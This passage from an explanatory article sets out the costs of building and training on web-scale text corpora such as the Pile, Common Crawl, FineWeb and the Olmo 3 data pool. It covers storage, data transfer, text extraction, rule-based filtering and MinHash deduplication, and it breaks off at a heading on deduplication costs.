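# What it costs to train on web-scale text corpora, and who can afford it

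## What web-scale corpora are, and where the costs arise

A web-scale corpus is a very large collection of text, mostly from crawls of the public web, used to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers measure its size in tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. In English, four tokens make about three words on average. *FineWeb*, a technical post by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, uses "web-scale" to mean, typically, more than 100 billion tokens from the web, or about 75 billion words.

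Several corpora of this size cost nothing to obtain. One of the earliest was the Pile, 825 GiB of mostly English text (about 300 billion tokens), which the volunteer research group EleutherAI released at the end of December 2020. Its original host later removed it, apparently over copyright, and a Hugging Face user, monology, posted a copy without five doubtful subsets in *No longer downloadable (and solution!)*. The Pile fits on a one-terabyte hard drive, but few of the people who could download it could train a large model on it. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The Pile* that they would ideally have trained a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, on their corpus. They lacked the resources, so they trained a much smaller one and estimated the rest. Kaddour (2023), in *The MiniPile Challenge for Data-Efficient Language Models*, found such corpora "often too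 large for academic budgets" and cut the Pile down to 6 GB so that researchers could train a small model on it in a day or two with a single graphics card.

What separates the download from the model is mostly computing, which has its own units.

### Parameters, FLOP, GPU-hours and the final run

A language model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts the next token well. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. Every token of training text requires arithmetic with the parameters, so the work grows with the size of the model and with the amount of text. Researchers count this work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and the usual estimate for a whole run is

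FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. The six stands for the approximate operations per parameter per token: two to compute a prediction, and four more to work out how each parameter should change.

A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, and here the chip is Nvidia's H100 unless another is named. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a testbed for comparing training sets, lists the FLOP and GPU-hours for runs of several sizes. Training a model with 412 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens of text takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP and 26 GPU-hours. Training one with 6.9 billion parameters on 276 billion tokens, a little less text than the Pile holds, takes 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP and 7,300 GPU-hours, or 38 days on a server with eight chips. Training a model of GPT-3's size on the same text would take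 about 25 times as many FLOP.

The number of GPU-hours needed to perform a given number of FLOP varies between training runs. In Li and colleagues' figures, each chip performs about 210 trillion operations a second in the small run and about 420 trillion in the large one. The share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves in useful arithmetic is called its utilisation. Differences in utilisation can leave two teams with quite different bills for training the same model on the same text.

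The final training run is the run that produces the released model, excluding the experiments before it. Where it begins and ends is a matter of choice, so anyone giving a figure for it needs to say what it includes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models' weights, training data and code. The paper reports that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. That total includes restarts after crashes and repeated trials of settings in the last stages, but not the research that produced the training recipe.

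### The Pile and its first models

EleutherAI began in July 2020 on a chat server, where a handful of enthusiasts set out to reproduce GPT-3. OpenAI had given few details of its training data and released none of it, so the group had to collect its own (EleutherAI, 2021). The obvious starting point was Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but after a brief look at what members called the "abject horror" of average Common Crawl text, they decided to build a better dataset.

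Gao and colleagues also had a research reason for doing so. Most large models at the time took most or all of their text from Common Crawl. Earlier work suggested that a model can learn a new field from fairly little text in that field, so a mixture of many smaller, better sources should teach a model more than web pages alone.

The Pile combines 22 sources, 14 of them newly assembled. The largest is text from Common Crawl, at 227 GiB, or a little over a quarter of the total. The next largest are a collection of pirated books (101 GiB), code from GitHub (95 GiB) and biomedical papers from PubMed Central (90 GiB). The other sources include court opinions, patents, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, film subtitles, proceedings of the European Parliament and, at under 1 GiB, the emails that US investigators seized from the energy company Enron. EleutherAI gave more weight to the sources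 it considered better by repeating them, so one full pass over the Pile includes Wikipedia three times and the PubMed papers twice, and covers 1,254 GiB.

Token counts for the Pile depend on whether repeated text is included. Gao and colleagues measured about 0.293 tokens per byte with the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. At that rate, the Pile has roughly 260 billion tokens without repeats and 395 billion in a pass that includes them. EleutherAI usually gives a round figure of 300 billion.

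To see whether the mixture helped, Gao and colleagues trained three identical models of 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 GB of text. One was trained on the Pile, one on raw Common Crawl and one on CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. They scored the models in bits per byte, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. On held-out text from the Pile, a test that favours the Pile model, that model scored 0.94, the raw-crawl model 1.13 and the CC-100 model 1.33. Results on outside tests were more mixed. The Pile model predicted Wikipedia articles much better than the other two, but on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it got 50.1 per cent right against 49.7 for CC-100.

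The first sizeable models trained on the full corpus were GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, which EleutherAI trained on idle Google chips and released in March 2021. EleutherAI's model card, *GPT-Neo 2.7B*, gives a training length of 420 billion tokens, close to one weighted pass. It also compares the model with Ada, a GPT-3 version that Gao and colleagues assume to be the same size. GPT-Neo scored 62 per cent on LAMBADA against Ada's 52, and 43 per cent against 36 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short scene. EleutherAI warned that some of its scores for OpenAI's models did not match the published ones, so the exact margins may be off. On the Pile's own held-out text, GPT-Neo 2.7B roughly matched the largest GPT-3, a model some 65 times its size, scoring 0.717 bits per byte against 0.718. GPT-Neo had trained on the same kinds of text, whereas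 GPT-3 had trained mostly on web pages and books.

GPT-Neo showed that volunteers with public data and borrowed chips could match a company's model of equal size. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*, a 2025 announcement of a successor corpus, describes GPT-Neo as the first large language model whose creators had also released its training data. It was still unclear whether the same people could do this at the size that had made GPT-3 famous. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3* reports that EleutherAI concluded its allotment of Google chips, though generous, would need at least two years to train such a model. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing, then offered its hardware without payment in exchange for an open model that its customers could use.

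Even so, a worldwide chip shortage delayed the project for months. The resulting model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022 with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. According to EleutherAI, it was then the largest language model that anyone could freely download.

### Common Crawl

Nearly every public corpus since the Pile starts from Common Crawl, a web archive run by a non-profit of the same name. Gil Elbaz founded the organisation in 2007 to give researchers without their own crawlers data that only large search companies then held. It has collected pages since 2008 and now holds more than 300 billion, over 10 petabytes in all. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, and its own figures for the size of each crawl range from two to five billion pages. Amazon hosts the archive without charge, and anyone may download it.

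Common Crawl is small for its influence, with about 18 staff in 2026. Card examined its tax filings in *Financing Common Crawl* and found that Elbaz's foundation gave about $4 million between 2007 and 2022, and that the only other contribution was $155,000 from Microsoft. OpenAI drew more than 80 per cent of GPT-3's training tokens from filtered Common Crawl text. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64 per cent of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

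Common Crawl covers only part of the web. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which site owners list what crawlers should not visit, and it cannot reach pages behind a login, which excludes much of social media. The archive stores pages largely as web servers delivered them, including menus, advertising, spam and many copies of the same page. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) estimates that the archive likely holds 100 trillion tokens or more. This looks like an underestimate, since Li and colleagues extracted 240 trillion from the crawls before 2023 alone.

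### How public corpora have grown

Those 240 trillion tokens make up DCLM-Pool, which Li and colleagues published in 2024 as raw material for filtering experiments. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) introduced Hugging Face's 15 trillion tokens of cleaned English web text, a set that has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion. The more recent pool behind Olmo 3 combines cleaned web pages with academic papers, code and encyclopedias.

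| Corpus | Year | Tokens | State of the text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2020 | about 300 billion | 22 chosen sources, cleaned | EleutherAI |
| DCLM-Pool | 2024 | 240 trillion | unfiltered web text | Li and colleagues |
| FineWeb | 2024 | 15 trillion | filtered; duplicates removed within each crawl | Penedo and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 pool | 2025 | 9.3 trillion | filtered; duplicates removed across all crawls | Ettinger and colleagues |

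The table lists DCLM-Pool as it was before cleaning and the Olmo 3 pool as it was after, so the 800-fold rise and the sharp fall that follows are not real changes in corpus size. For the web text in the Olmo 3 pool, Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents, more than the 200 billion in DCLM-Pool. Simple rules that filtered out spam, fragments and languages other than English cut that to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, about one in 26 of the original documents. These hold 8.1 trillion of the pool's 9.3 trillion tokens.

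Even two cleaned datasets can differ in size for reasons that have little to do with how much text their makers had. After basic filtering, Penedo and colleagues had 36 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates within each crawl separately left 20 trillion, while removing them across all 96 crawls at once left 4 trillion. They kept the larger set because models trained on it scored better, and further filters reduced it to 15 trillion. A smaller problem is that Penedo and colleagues counted tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and Li and colleagues with GPT-NeoX's, and different tokenizers split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

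The amount of text a model trains on can also differ from the size of the pool. Ettinger and colleagues drew a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from their 9.3 trillion, leaving out much of the web text and using the code about three times. According to EleutherAI, Alibaba's Qwen 3 trained on 36 trillion tokens. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* gives the usual range as 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, which now puts the Pile near the bottom.

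Cleaned datasets give a fairer measure of the growth, and they grew about fifty-fold in under four years, from the Pile to FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues calculate that FineWeb is large enough for a model of more than 500 billion parameters, on the rule of thumb that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A lack of free English text therefore no longer stops a small group from training a large model, but by the formula above, a run with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 2,700 times as much as the 7,300-hour run in *DataComp-LM*.

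### Where the money goes

Between the free archive and a finished model, a developer pays at six steps.

- Storage comes first, because the developer must download the text and keep it close to the machines that will process it, and DCLM-Pool takes up 370 terabytes even after compression.
- Cleaning means extracting readable text from web pages, throwing out spam and removing duplicates, work that Hugging Face spread over thousands of ordinary processor cores.
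- Model-based filtering uses AI models to score, screen or rewrite documents, as when Ettinger and colleagues ran a 12-billion-parameter model over the first page of each of some 156 million PDFs to find personal data.
- Rights cost money whether the developer buys licences, defends lawsuits or, as EleutherAI did for the Pile's successor, takes legal advice on which texts are free to use.
- Training is the final run itself, whose compute grows with the model's parameters multiplied by its tokens.
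- Experiments are the trial runs that settle the recipe, and Penedo and colleagues spent an estimated 80,000 GPU-hours on more than 70 small models to decide how to filter and deduplicate FineWeb.

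## Downloading and storing the text

Common Crawl publishes every crawl in two main versions, and the choice between them affects every later cost. WARC files hold what each web server sent back, including the page's full HTML, along with a record of the crawler's request. WET files hold only the plain text that Common Crawl has extracted from the HTML. Common Crawl's *Get Started* page shows both versions of Wikipedia's article on Saturn, taken from different crawls. The HTML is about 635,000 bytes and the plain text about 80,000. The plain text begins with "Jump to content", "Main menu" and "move to sidebar" because the extraction keeps the page's menus as well as the article.

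*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of the August 2026 crawl, the most recent with published figures. The April 2024 figures come from *April 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez, 2024). A tebibyte (TiB) is about 1.1 terabytes.

| | April 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 2.7 billion | 2.14 billion |
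| Uncompressed content | 386 TiB | 360 TiB |
| WARC files, compressed | 81.7 TiB | 84.8 TiB |
| WET files, compressed | 7.5 TiB | 5.8 TiB |

The newer crawl has a fifth fewer pages, yet its WARC files are larger. After compression, the average page grew from about 33 KB in 2024 to 44 KB in 2026, while its plain text stayed at about 3 KB. Part of the increase may be because Common Crawl raised the size at which it truncates pages from 1 MiB to 5 MiB in March 2025. A builder who starts from WARC now handles more than 14 times as many bytes as one who starts from WET. The gap is narrower across the crawls from 2013 to 2024, for which *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, a 2025 paper on building an Arabic model, puts the WARC files at roughly 5.9 petabytes and the WET files at 751 terabytes.

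### Getting the text out of the HTML

Builders use the larger WARC files because they want to extract the text themselves. Hugging Face started FineWeb from WARC files after finding the ready-made text in WET files "suboptimal" for training. To check that choice, it processed one 2019 crawl both ways, extracting text from the WARC files with Trafilatura, an open-source program that tries to keep a page's main text and drop the rest. Extraction was among the most expensive steps in making FineWeb, and Hugging Face considers WET files a reasonable compromise for teams with less money.

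The cost of extracting the text depends heavily on the program. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another pipeline for training data, timed several on 10,000 WARC files, about a tenth of a crawl, using one rented Amazon server. Trafilatura took 47.3 hours and Resiliparse took 6.6. A whole crawl would take the same server about 470 hours with Trafilatura or 66 with Resiliparse. At an assumed rate of $2 an hour, that would cost about $950 or $130. Processing all 5.9 petabytes, about 63 crawls of the present size, would cost about $60,000 or $8,400.

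It is unclear whether text from Trafilatura, the slower program, produces a better model. In *FLUX*, Trafilatura kept fewer English tokens than Resiliparse (35.5 billion against 54.6 billion), but small models trained on its output scored higher on a combined benchmark (0.433 against 0.409). *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) found that Resiliparse did better. Its tests included runs with seven-billion-parameter models that took at least 3,700 GPU-hours each, so comparing extraction programs can cost much more than running one.

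### Storage and transfer prices

Amazon hosts Common Crawl's archive free, but anyone who stores their own copy on Amazon Web Services (AWS) pays the usual rates. Toor, of the storage company Cloudian, lists the 2026 prices of Amazon's standard storage service, S3, as $0.023 per gigabyte per month for the first 50 TB, $0.022 for the next 450 TB and $0.021 beyond that. AWS's *Amazon S3* pricing page defines a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes and a terabyte as 1,024 gigabytes, so the August 2026 WARC files come to about 86,800 GB. The first 51,200 GB cost $1,178 a month and the remaining 35,600 GB cost $783, for a total of about $1,960. The WET files from the same crawl cost about $140 a month.

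Moving data out of Amazon's cloud costs more than keeping it there for a month. The first 100 GB each month are free. After that, the US price is $0.09 per gigabyte up to 10 TB, $0.085 for the next 40 TB and $0.07 for the next 100 TB. Moving the August WARC files from S3 to a cluster elsewhere would cost about $6,900, roughly as much as storing them on S3 for three and a half months. Amazon charges this each time the files leave.

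Builders can avoid most of this cost by processing the files in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, where the free copy is stored. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 FAQs*, Amazon doesn't charge for moving data between its servers and its storage within one region. A builder can rent servers in Virginia, read the WARC files directly from Common Crawl's copy, extract the text and save only the result. FineWeb takes up 44 TB and draws on 96 crawls, an average of about 460 GB per crawl. Moving the text from one crawl of that size out of Amazon's cloud costs about $30. Common Crawl recommends working in the Virginia region whenever possible.

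People outside Amazon's cloud can download the archive over the ordinary web, also without charge. At a full one gigabit per second, the August WET files take about 14 hours and that month's WARC files more than eight days. All the WARC files from 2013 to 2024 would take about a year and a half.

The free service also has limits. Common Crawl can handle a few thousand requests a second across all its users, and it introduced rate limits in November 2023 after a few aggressive downloaders had slowed the service for everyone (Common Crawl, 2025). In July 2025 one user attempted 100,000 requests a second, which also disrupted access for people working inside Amazon's cloud. The following month Devgan (2025) asked on Common Crawl's mailing list about copying several months of data to a server with another provider. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl replied that anyone outside Amazon's cloud must use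 the web address, and that its rate limit is intentional. In May 2026 Common Crawl also put a full copy of one crawl on Hugging Face, with faster access from some Google and European Amazon data centres.

### How far the text shrinks

Before training, a builder converts the text into tokens and stores each one as a number. The space each number takes depends on the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can produce. Two bytes can represent 65,536 values, enough for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. At two bytes each, the Pile's 300 billion tokens take up 600 GB, about a third less than the original text.

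Many newer vocabularies are too large for two-byte token IDs, so builders usually use four bytes per token. At that size, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens take up 60 TB. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) also assumes four bytes, and estimates 32 TB for the 8 trillion tokens used to train SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, and 23.7 TB for the 5.93 trillion used to train the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

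Converting text to tokens does not always save space. FineWeb's 44 TB of stored text takes up about three bytes per token, less than four-byte tokens would. Most of the reduction happens earlier, when builders discard the HTML and then filter what remains. FineWeb is more than 130 times smaller than the 5.9 petabytes of WARC files it came from. *Infini-News* (2026), which processed 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, reports a roughly hundredfold reduction from keeping only the cleaned text and a few details such as the title and date.

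Here is what each stage would cost to keep on S3 for a month, at the prices above.

| What a builder keeps | Size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, as two-byte tokens | 600 GB | $13 |
| One crawl's WET files (August 2026) | 5.8 TiB | $140 |
| FineWeb, as published | 44 TB | $940 |
| 15 trillion four-byte tokens | 60 TB | $1,280 |
| One crawl's WARC files (August 2026) | 84.8 TiB | $1,960 |
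| DCLM-Pool, compressed | 370 TB | $7,600 |
| All WARC files, 2013 to 2024 | 5.9 PB | $116,000 |

### Feeding text to the chips

A training run also has to read its text fast enough to keep the chips busy. Suppose a model with 32 billion parameters processes 1,960 tokens per second on each chip. By the formula of six FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 376 trillion operations a second, within the range of Li and colleagues' runs. On 1,024 chips, the number Ettinger and colleagues used for their 32-billion-parameter model, the whole run processes

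1,960 × 1,024 ≈ 2 million tokens per second,

which at four bytes per token is about 8 MB per second.

A single hard drive reading straight through a file can supply text more than ten times as fast as the run needs it. But builders shuffle their text, so the drive has to read it in scattered pieces, which is slower. If each piece is 8,192 tokens long, the run needs about 245 pieces a second. One hard drive can manage perhaps one or two hundred scattered reads a second, so a few drives, or one solid-state drive (SSD), would be enough.

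The chips' own network has far more capacity than this. Each chip in Ettinger and colleagues' cluster had a link of 200 gigabits (25 GB) per second, mainly for exchanging results with other chips. The text for all 1,024 chips would use about a three-thousandth of one link's capacity. Smaller models process text faster because each token needs less arithmetic. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 processed 7,700 tokens per second on each chip, but even on 1,024 chips that would come to only 32 MB per second.

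### Where storage is a barrier

Storing the text is a minor expense for a group that can pay for the training run. Keeping the 5.9 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 mix on S3 would cost about $500 a month. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took nearly 1.4 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $1.4 million even at one dollar per hour.

Storage becomes expensive when a builder keeps the raw material. Holding all the WARC files from 2013 to 2024 on S3 would cost about $1.4 million a year, as much as that hypothetical chip bill, and any second copy or half-processed version would add to it. Builders can avoid most of the expense by reading from the free copy and deleting intermediate files, but they then have to process the archive again if they want to try a different extraction program.

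Buying drives is cheaper over time than renting storage, but drive prices have risen steeply. Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, reported in September that demand from AI data centres had doubled the price of both hard drives and SSDs. By November, Loynds (2026), in *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled*, had also cited disrupted helium supplies. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* gives a price of $22,600 for a 30 TB SSD, which implies about $1,200 for a hard drive of the same size. At that price, enough hard drives for 5.9 petabytes would cost about $240,000, the same as two months of S3 storage, before counting servers, electricity or spare copies. Small buyers may also struggle to get them, since Tom's Hardware reports that hard drives are sold out through 2027.

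University groups have the most trouble with these costs when they use a source other than Common Crawl. For *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of European Portuguese from 411 TB of WARC files in Arquivo.pt, Portugal's national web archive. Downloading through the archive's public interface was too slow, so they got permission to install their own server inside the archive, with 64 processor cores and 1.2 petabytes of disk. This made the work about 20 times faster, but the first stage, which included extracting the text, still took three weeks. Filtering and deduplication took another week and a half on seven machines of a supercomputer in Barcelona. The finished corpus has 41 billion tokens, which would take up 82 GB at two bytes each.

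Shared resources can reduce how much text smaller groups have to download and store. Purdue RCAC (2026), the research computing centre at Purdue University, keeps the 6.5 TB of WET files from the January 2026 crawl on its cluster so that its users don't each have to download them. *Infini-News* offers searchable indexes that let researchers find and download only the relevant articles, which cuts the transfer from terabytes to megabytes. Neither provides everything needed to build a large corpus from scratch, but many research projects need much less.

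PDFs are harder, because Common Crawl often has only part of the file. It cuts off files above 5 MiB, and before March 2025 the limit was 1 MiB. A truncated web page still yields text, but a PDF normally keeps the index to its contents at the end, so a truncated one may not open properly. Builders who want the complete files must download them again from the original websites and store them. Ettinger and colleagues worked with about 156 million PDFs. Assuming an average of one megabyte each, these would take up 156 TB, more than the WARC files of an entire crawl. Converting PDFs to text adds to the cost, since builders often use AI models that read images of the pages.

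## Cleaning and deduplicating on ordinary processors

Most freshly extracted web text is useless for training. It contains spam, leftover navigation menus, fragments of a few words, pages in languages the builder does not want and many copies of the same page. Ordinary server processors (CPUs), which rent for a few cents an hour each, can remove all this without AI chips.

The best-documented case is the web text for Olmo 3, released in late 2025. Ettinger and colleagues published the number of documents left after every stage and an itemised bill for the filtering. They started from 104 crawls dating from mid-2013 to the end of 2024. For some of these they reused text already extracted for DCLM-Pool, which saved part of the extraction cost.

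| Stage | Documents left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 252.6 billion | |
| Rule-based filters | 38.7 billion | 85% |
| Exact deduplication | 12.7 billion | 67% |
| Near-duplicate removal | 9.8 billion | 23% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 1% |

### Filtering by rules

The filters ran one after another, so each processed only the documents that the earlier ones had kept. The costs in the table below divide the total filtering bill of about $11,300 in proportion to running time.

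| Filter | What it removes | Documents removed | Share of time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | Addresses with banned words | 2.3 billion | 1.7% | $190 |
| Length | Very short or very long documents | 103.4 billion | 8.0% | $910 |
| Symbols | Documents with too few letters and digits | 56.5 billion | 4.1% | $470 |
| Repetition | Documents that mostly repeat themselves | 32.1 billion | 31.4% | $3,550 |
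| Line cleaning | Lines such as "items in cart", and documents with nothing else | 7.1 billion | 10.0% | $1,130 |
| Language | Documents not in English | 6.2 billion | 14.3% | $1,620 |
| Sentence checks | Documents with many odd sentences, such as ones full of capitals | 9.3 billion | 5.9% | $660 |
| Quality scoring | Nothing | 0 | 24.6% | $2,780 |

The three rules that check web address, length and symbols took 14 per cent of the time, cost about $1,600 and removed 63 per cent of the documents. The repetition filter cost more than twice as much because it counts repeated text within every document. A similar filter in *FLUX* computes 13 measures for each document, covering repeated lines, paragraphs and phrases of two to ten words. Quality scoring took a quarter of the time but removed nothing at this stage, because Ettinger and colleagues used the scores later to decide which documents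 to leave out and which to repeat.

The order of the filters affects the cost but not the result, because a document that fails a rule will fail it whenever it is applied. Builders can therefore save money by running slow filters late, when fewer documents remain. About 54 billion documents remained when Olmo 3's language filter ran. If it had run first and taken as long per document, it would have needed roughly 690 hours instead of 147, adding about $6,000 to the bill.

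The order of the filters also affects how much each one appears to remove. Olmo 3's language filter removed only 2.4 per cent of the starting documents, probably because earlier rules had already caught most text in other languages. In *FLUX*, language identification came near the start and set aside 81 per cent of all tokens.

Ettinger and colleagues spent about $11,300 on filtering, which took 1,030 hours on rented Amazon machines with 128 processors each, at about $11 an hour. That is about 4.5 cents per million documents. The work would take one machine 43 days, or a hundred machines about ten hours for the same money. The total excludes extraction, deduplication, storage and staff. Staff were probably the largest of these costs, since about a dozen people worked on preparing the data, and one experienced engineer in the United States costs roughly $11,300 a month.

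### Removing exact copies

Common Crawl visits many pages repeatedly, and a page that hasn't changed produces an identical document each time. To find these copies, Ettinger and colleagues computed a 128-bit hash of each document's text during filtering. A hash is a number calculated from the text, and identical texts always have the same hash. Different texts could share a hash by accident, but with 38.7 billion documents and 128 bits, the chance of this happening even once is far below one in a trillion.

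Removing copies within each crawl eliminated 24 per cent of the 38.7 billion documents, and then removing copies across all the crawls eliminated another 43 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the exact copies were therefore found only by comparing different crawls. A builder who deduplicates each crawl separately, as Hugging Face did for FineWeb, leaves these in.

Exact deduplication is cheap because the program compares hashes instead of whole documents. At 16 bytes each, 38.7 billion hashes take up about 620 GB, which is more than most servers can hold in memory. The program therefore usually sorts the hashes into bins on disk. Identical hashes always go in the same bin, so it can load one bin at a time. With 100 bins, it needs about 6 GB of memory.

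### Finding near-copies

A news agency story on 50 websites gives 50 different documents, because each site adds its own headline, date and footer. Their hashes have nothing in common, so finding them takes a measure of how similar two texts are. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues listed every run of five consecutive tokens in each document and compared the lists. The similarity *s* of two documents, known as Jaccard similarity, is

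s = (runs that occur in both) / (distinct runs that occur in either).

An article of 1,000 tokens has 996 runs of five consecutive tokens. Replacing 20 scattered tokens breaks 100 of those runs and creates 100 new ones, so the old and new versions share 896 of the 1,096 runs found in either, a similarity of 0.82. Replacing 50 tokens lowers the similarity to 0.60.

Measuring every pair this way is impractical at web scale. A corpus of 12.7 billion documents has about 8 × 10^19 pairs, and a cluster that compared a billion pairs a second would need more than 2,500 years. MinHash, the standard method, avoids nearly all of these comparisons in two steps.

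The first step replaces each document with a short signature. A hash function turns every run in the document into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest. When two documents go through the same function, each distinct run in the pair is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the documents keep the same number only if that run occurs in both. The chance of a match is therefore *s*. Repeating this with *k* different functions gives each document a signature of *k* numbers, and the share of them that match estimates *s*. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali web text, gives the standard error of this estimate as √(s(1 − s)/k). With 64 functions and a similarity of 0.5, that is about 0.06.

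The second step decides which documents to compare at all. The program divides each signature into bands and compares two documents only if all the numbers in at least one band match. Olmo 3's signatures have 286 numbers, in 26 bands of 11. All 11 numbers in a band match with probability s^11, so a band fails to match with probability 1 − s^11, and all 26 fail with probability (1 − s^11)^26. The chance that the program compares two documents is therefore

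P = 1 − (1 − s^11)^26.

This is about 0.90 at a similarity of 0.8 and about 0.09 at 0.6. In the example above, the program would usually catch the version with 20 changed tokens and usually miss the one with 50.

Builders choose the number and size of the bands to suit their corpus and their budget. The developers of *MegaMath* (2025), a collection of mathematical text, took their processor capacity into account and considered only signatures of 110 to 128 numbers. They settled on 11 bands of 10. *SomaliWeb v1* used 16 bands of 4. The formula gives these chances of comparing two documents:

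| Similarity | Olmo 3 (26 × 11) | *MegaMath* (11 × 10) | *SomaliWeb v1* (16 × 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.71 | above 0.99 |
| 0.9 | above 0.99 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

*MegaMath*'s signatures take less than half the space of Olmo 3's, but they miss about three in ten document pairs at a similarity of 0.8, while Olmo 3's miss one in ten. The Somali settings miss almost none but lead to many unnecessary comparisons. That is practical for a corpus of about a million documents, where the program can check each candidate pair exactly and keep the pairs above 0.8, but it would not be for billions of documents.

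Ettinger and colleagues also had to check their candidates, because MinHash links documents in chains. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C have little in common. For groups of fewer than 500 documents, they compared every pair, at most about 125,000 comparisons per group. For larger groups, they ran MinHash again with a much stricter setting of 200 bands of 31. They kept the most recently crawled document from each set of true near-copies.

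The last stage removed passages repeated across otherwise different pages, such as cookie notices and page footers. The program looked for any stretch of at least 500 bytes that appeared more than once and deleted the repeats, keeping at least one copy. This removed 14 per cent of the text, leaving 36.5 TB, but barely changed the number of documents.

### Why it needs memory and fast disks

The filters can process each document separately, so a builder can spread the work over any number of cheap machines. Deduplication has to bring together matching documents from anywhere in the corpus, so it is limited by memory and disks.

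Olmo 3's 12.7 billion documents have about 330 billion bands. Storing eight bytes for each band takes 2.6 TB, not counting the record of which document each band came from. Some programs hold this table in memory. One of them, *Fastdedup*, needed about 23 GB of memory for a FineWeb sample of 10 billion tokens, according to its developer. All of FineWeb is 1,500 times larger, so it would need about 35 TB if memory use grew in proportion. Hugging Face's tool keeps its memory use low by writing each stage to disk, which causes heavy disk traffic.

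Ettinger and colleagues also worked from disk, using a program they wrote for the purpose. The program's guide, the Allen Institute for AI's *Duplodocus CLI*, recommends working entirely in memory only for datasets under 100 GB. The program can process larger datasets from disk with as little as 8 to 16 GB of memory, but its intermediate files take up three to five times as much space as the input. The guide recommends fast solid-state drives inside the machine, because network storage is too slow, and its example setup joins eight of them into one array. It also recommends the same type of Amazon machine that Ettinger and colleagues used for filtering.

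Adding machines helps with only some of the steps. Several machines can share the work of computing signatures or deleting duplicates, but a single machine has to gather all the matches and work out which documents belong to the same group.

Splitting the corpus is the simplest way around these limits, but it makes deduplication less thorough. Ettinger and colleagues divided their documents into 32 parts of about 400 million each and removed near-duplicates within each part but not across parts. If the assignment was random, any two near-copies had a one in 32 chance of landing in the same part. A page with 320 near-copies would have about ten in each part, and one from each part would survive, leaving 32. The share of near-duplicates on the web is therefore probably higher than the 23 per cent that this stage removed.

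Some builders save memory with a Bloom filter, a table of bits that records which phrases have already appeared without storing the phrases themselves. It sometimes misidentifies a new phrase as a repeat, but a larger table makes this less frequent. *FLUX* removes a paragraph if more than 80 per cent of its phrases are already in the table. At an error rate of one in a thousand and an expected 100 billion phrases, the table takes up about 180 GB. A test run at this setting took 37 minutes and kept 944 GB of text. A run at an error rate of one in ten trillion kept the same amount but took about two hours or more. *FLUX* deduplicated only two crawls together, and a single table for all of Common Crawl's crawls would not fit in memory.

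The effect of the deduplication method on the finished model is less clear. *Blu-WERP* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier pipeline from the same developers as *FLUX*, reports results for one-billion-parameter models trained on text deduplicated in four ways. Exact matching plus MinHash gave an average benchmark score of 48.2 per cent. Also removing repeated passages raised it to 49.2, and the better of two Bloom filter settings gave the same score. A one-point gap between small models is weak evidence, but it suggests that a builder without the machines for a three-stage process loses little by using a Bloom filter.

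Builders also disagree about how much repetition to remove. Penedo and colleagues got better models from the version of FineWeb that kept copies from different crawls. Ettinger and colleagues removed as much repetition as they could, then put some back by using the best text up to seven times in the training mix. They reasoned that many copies of a page are only a weak sign of quality, so it is better for builders to choose what to repeat.

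### What deduplication costs

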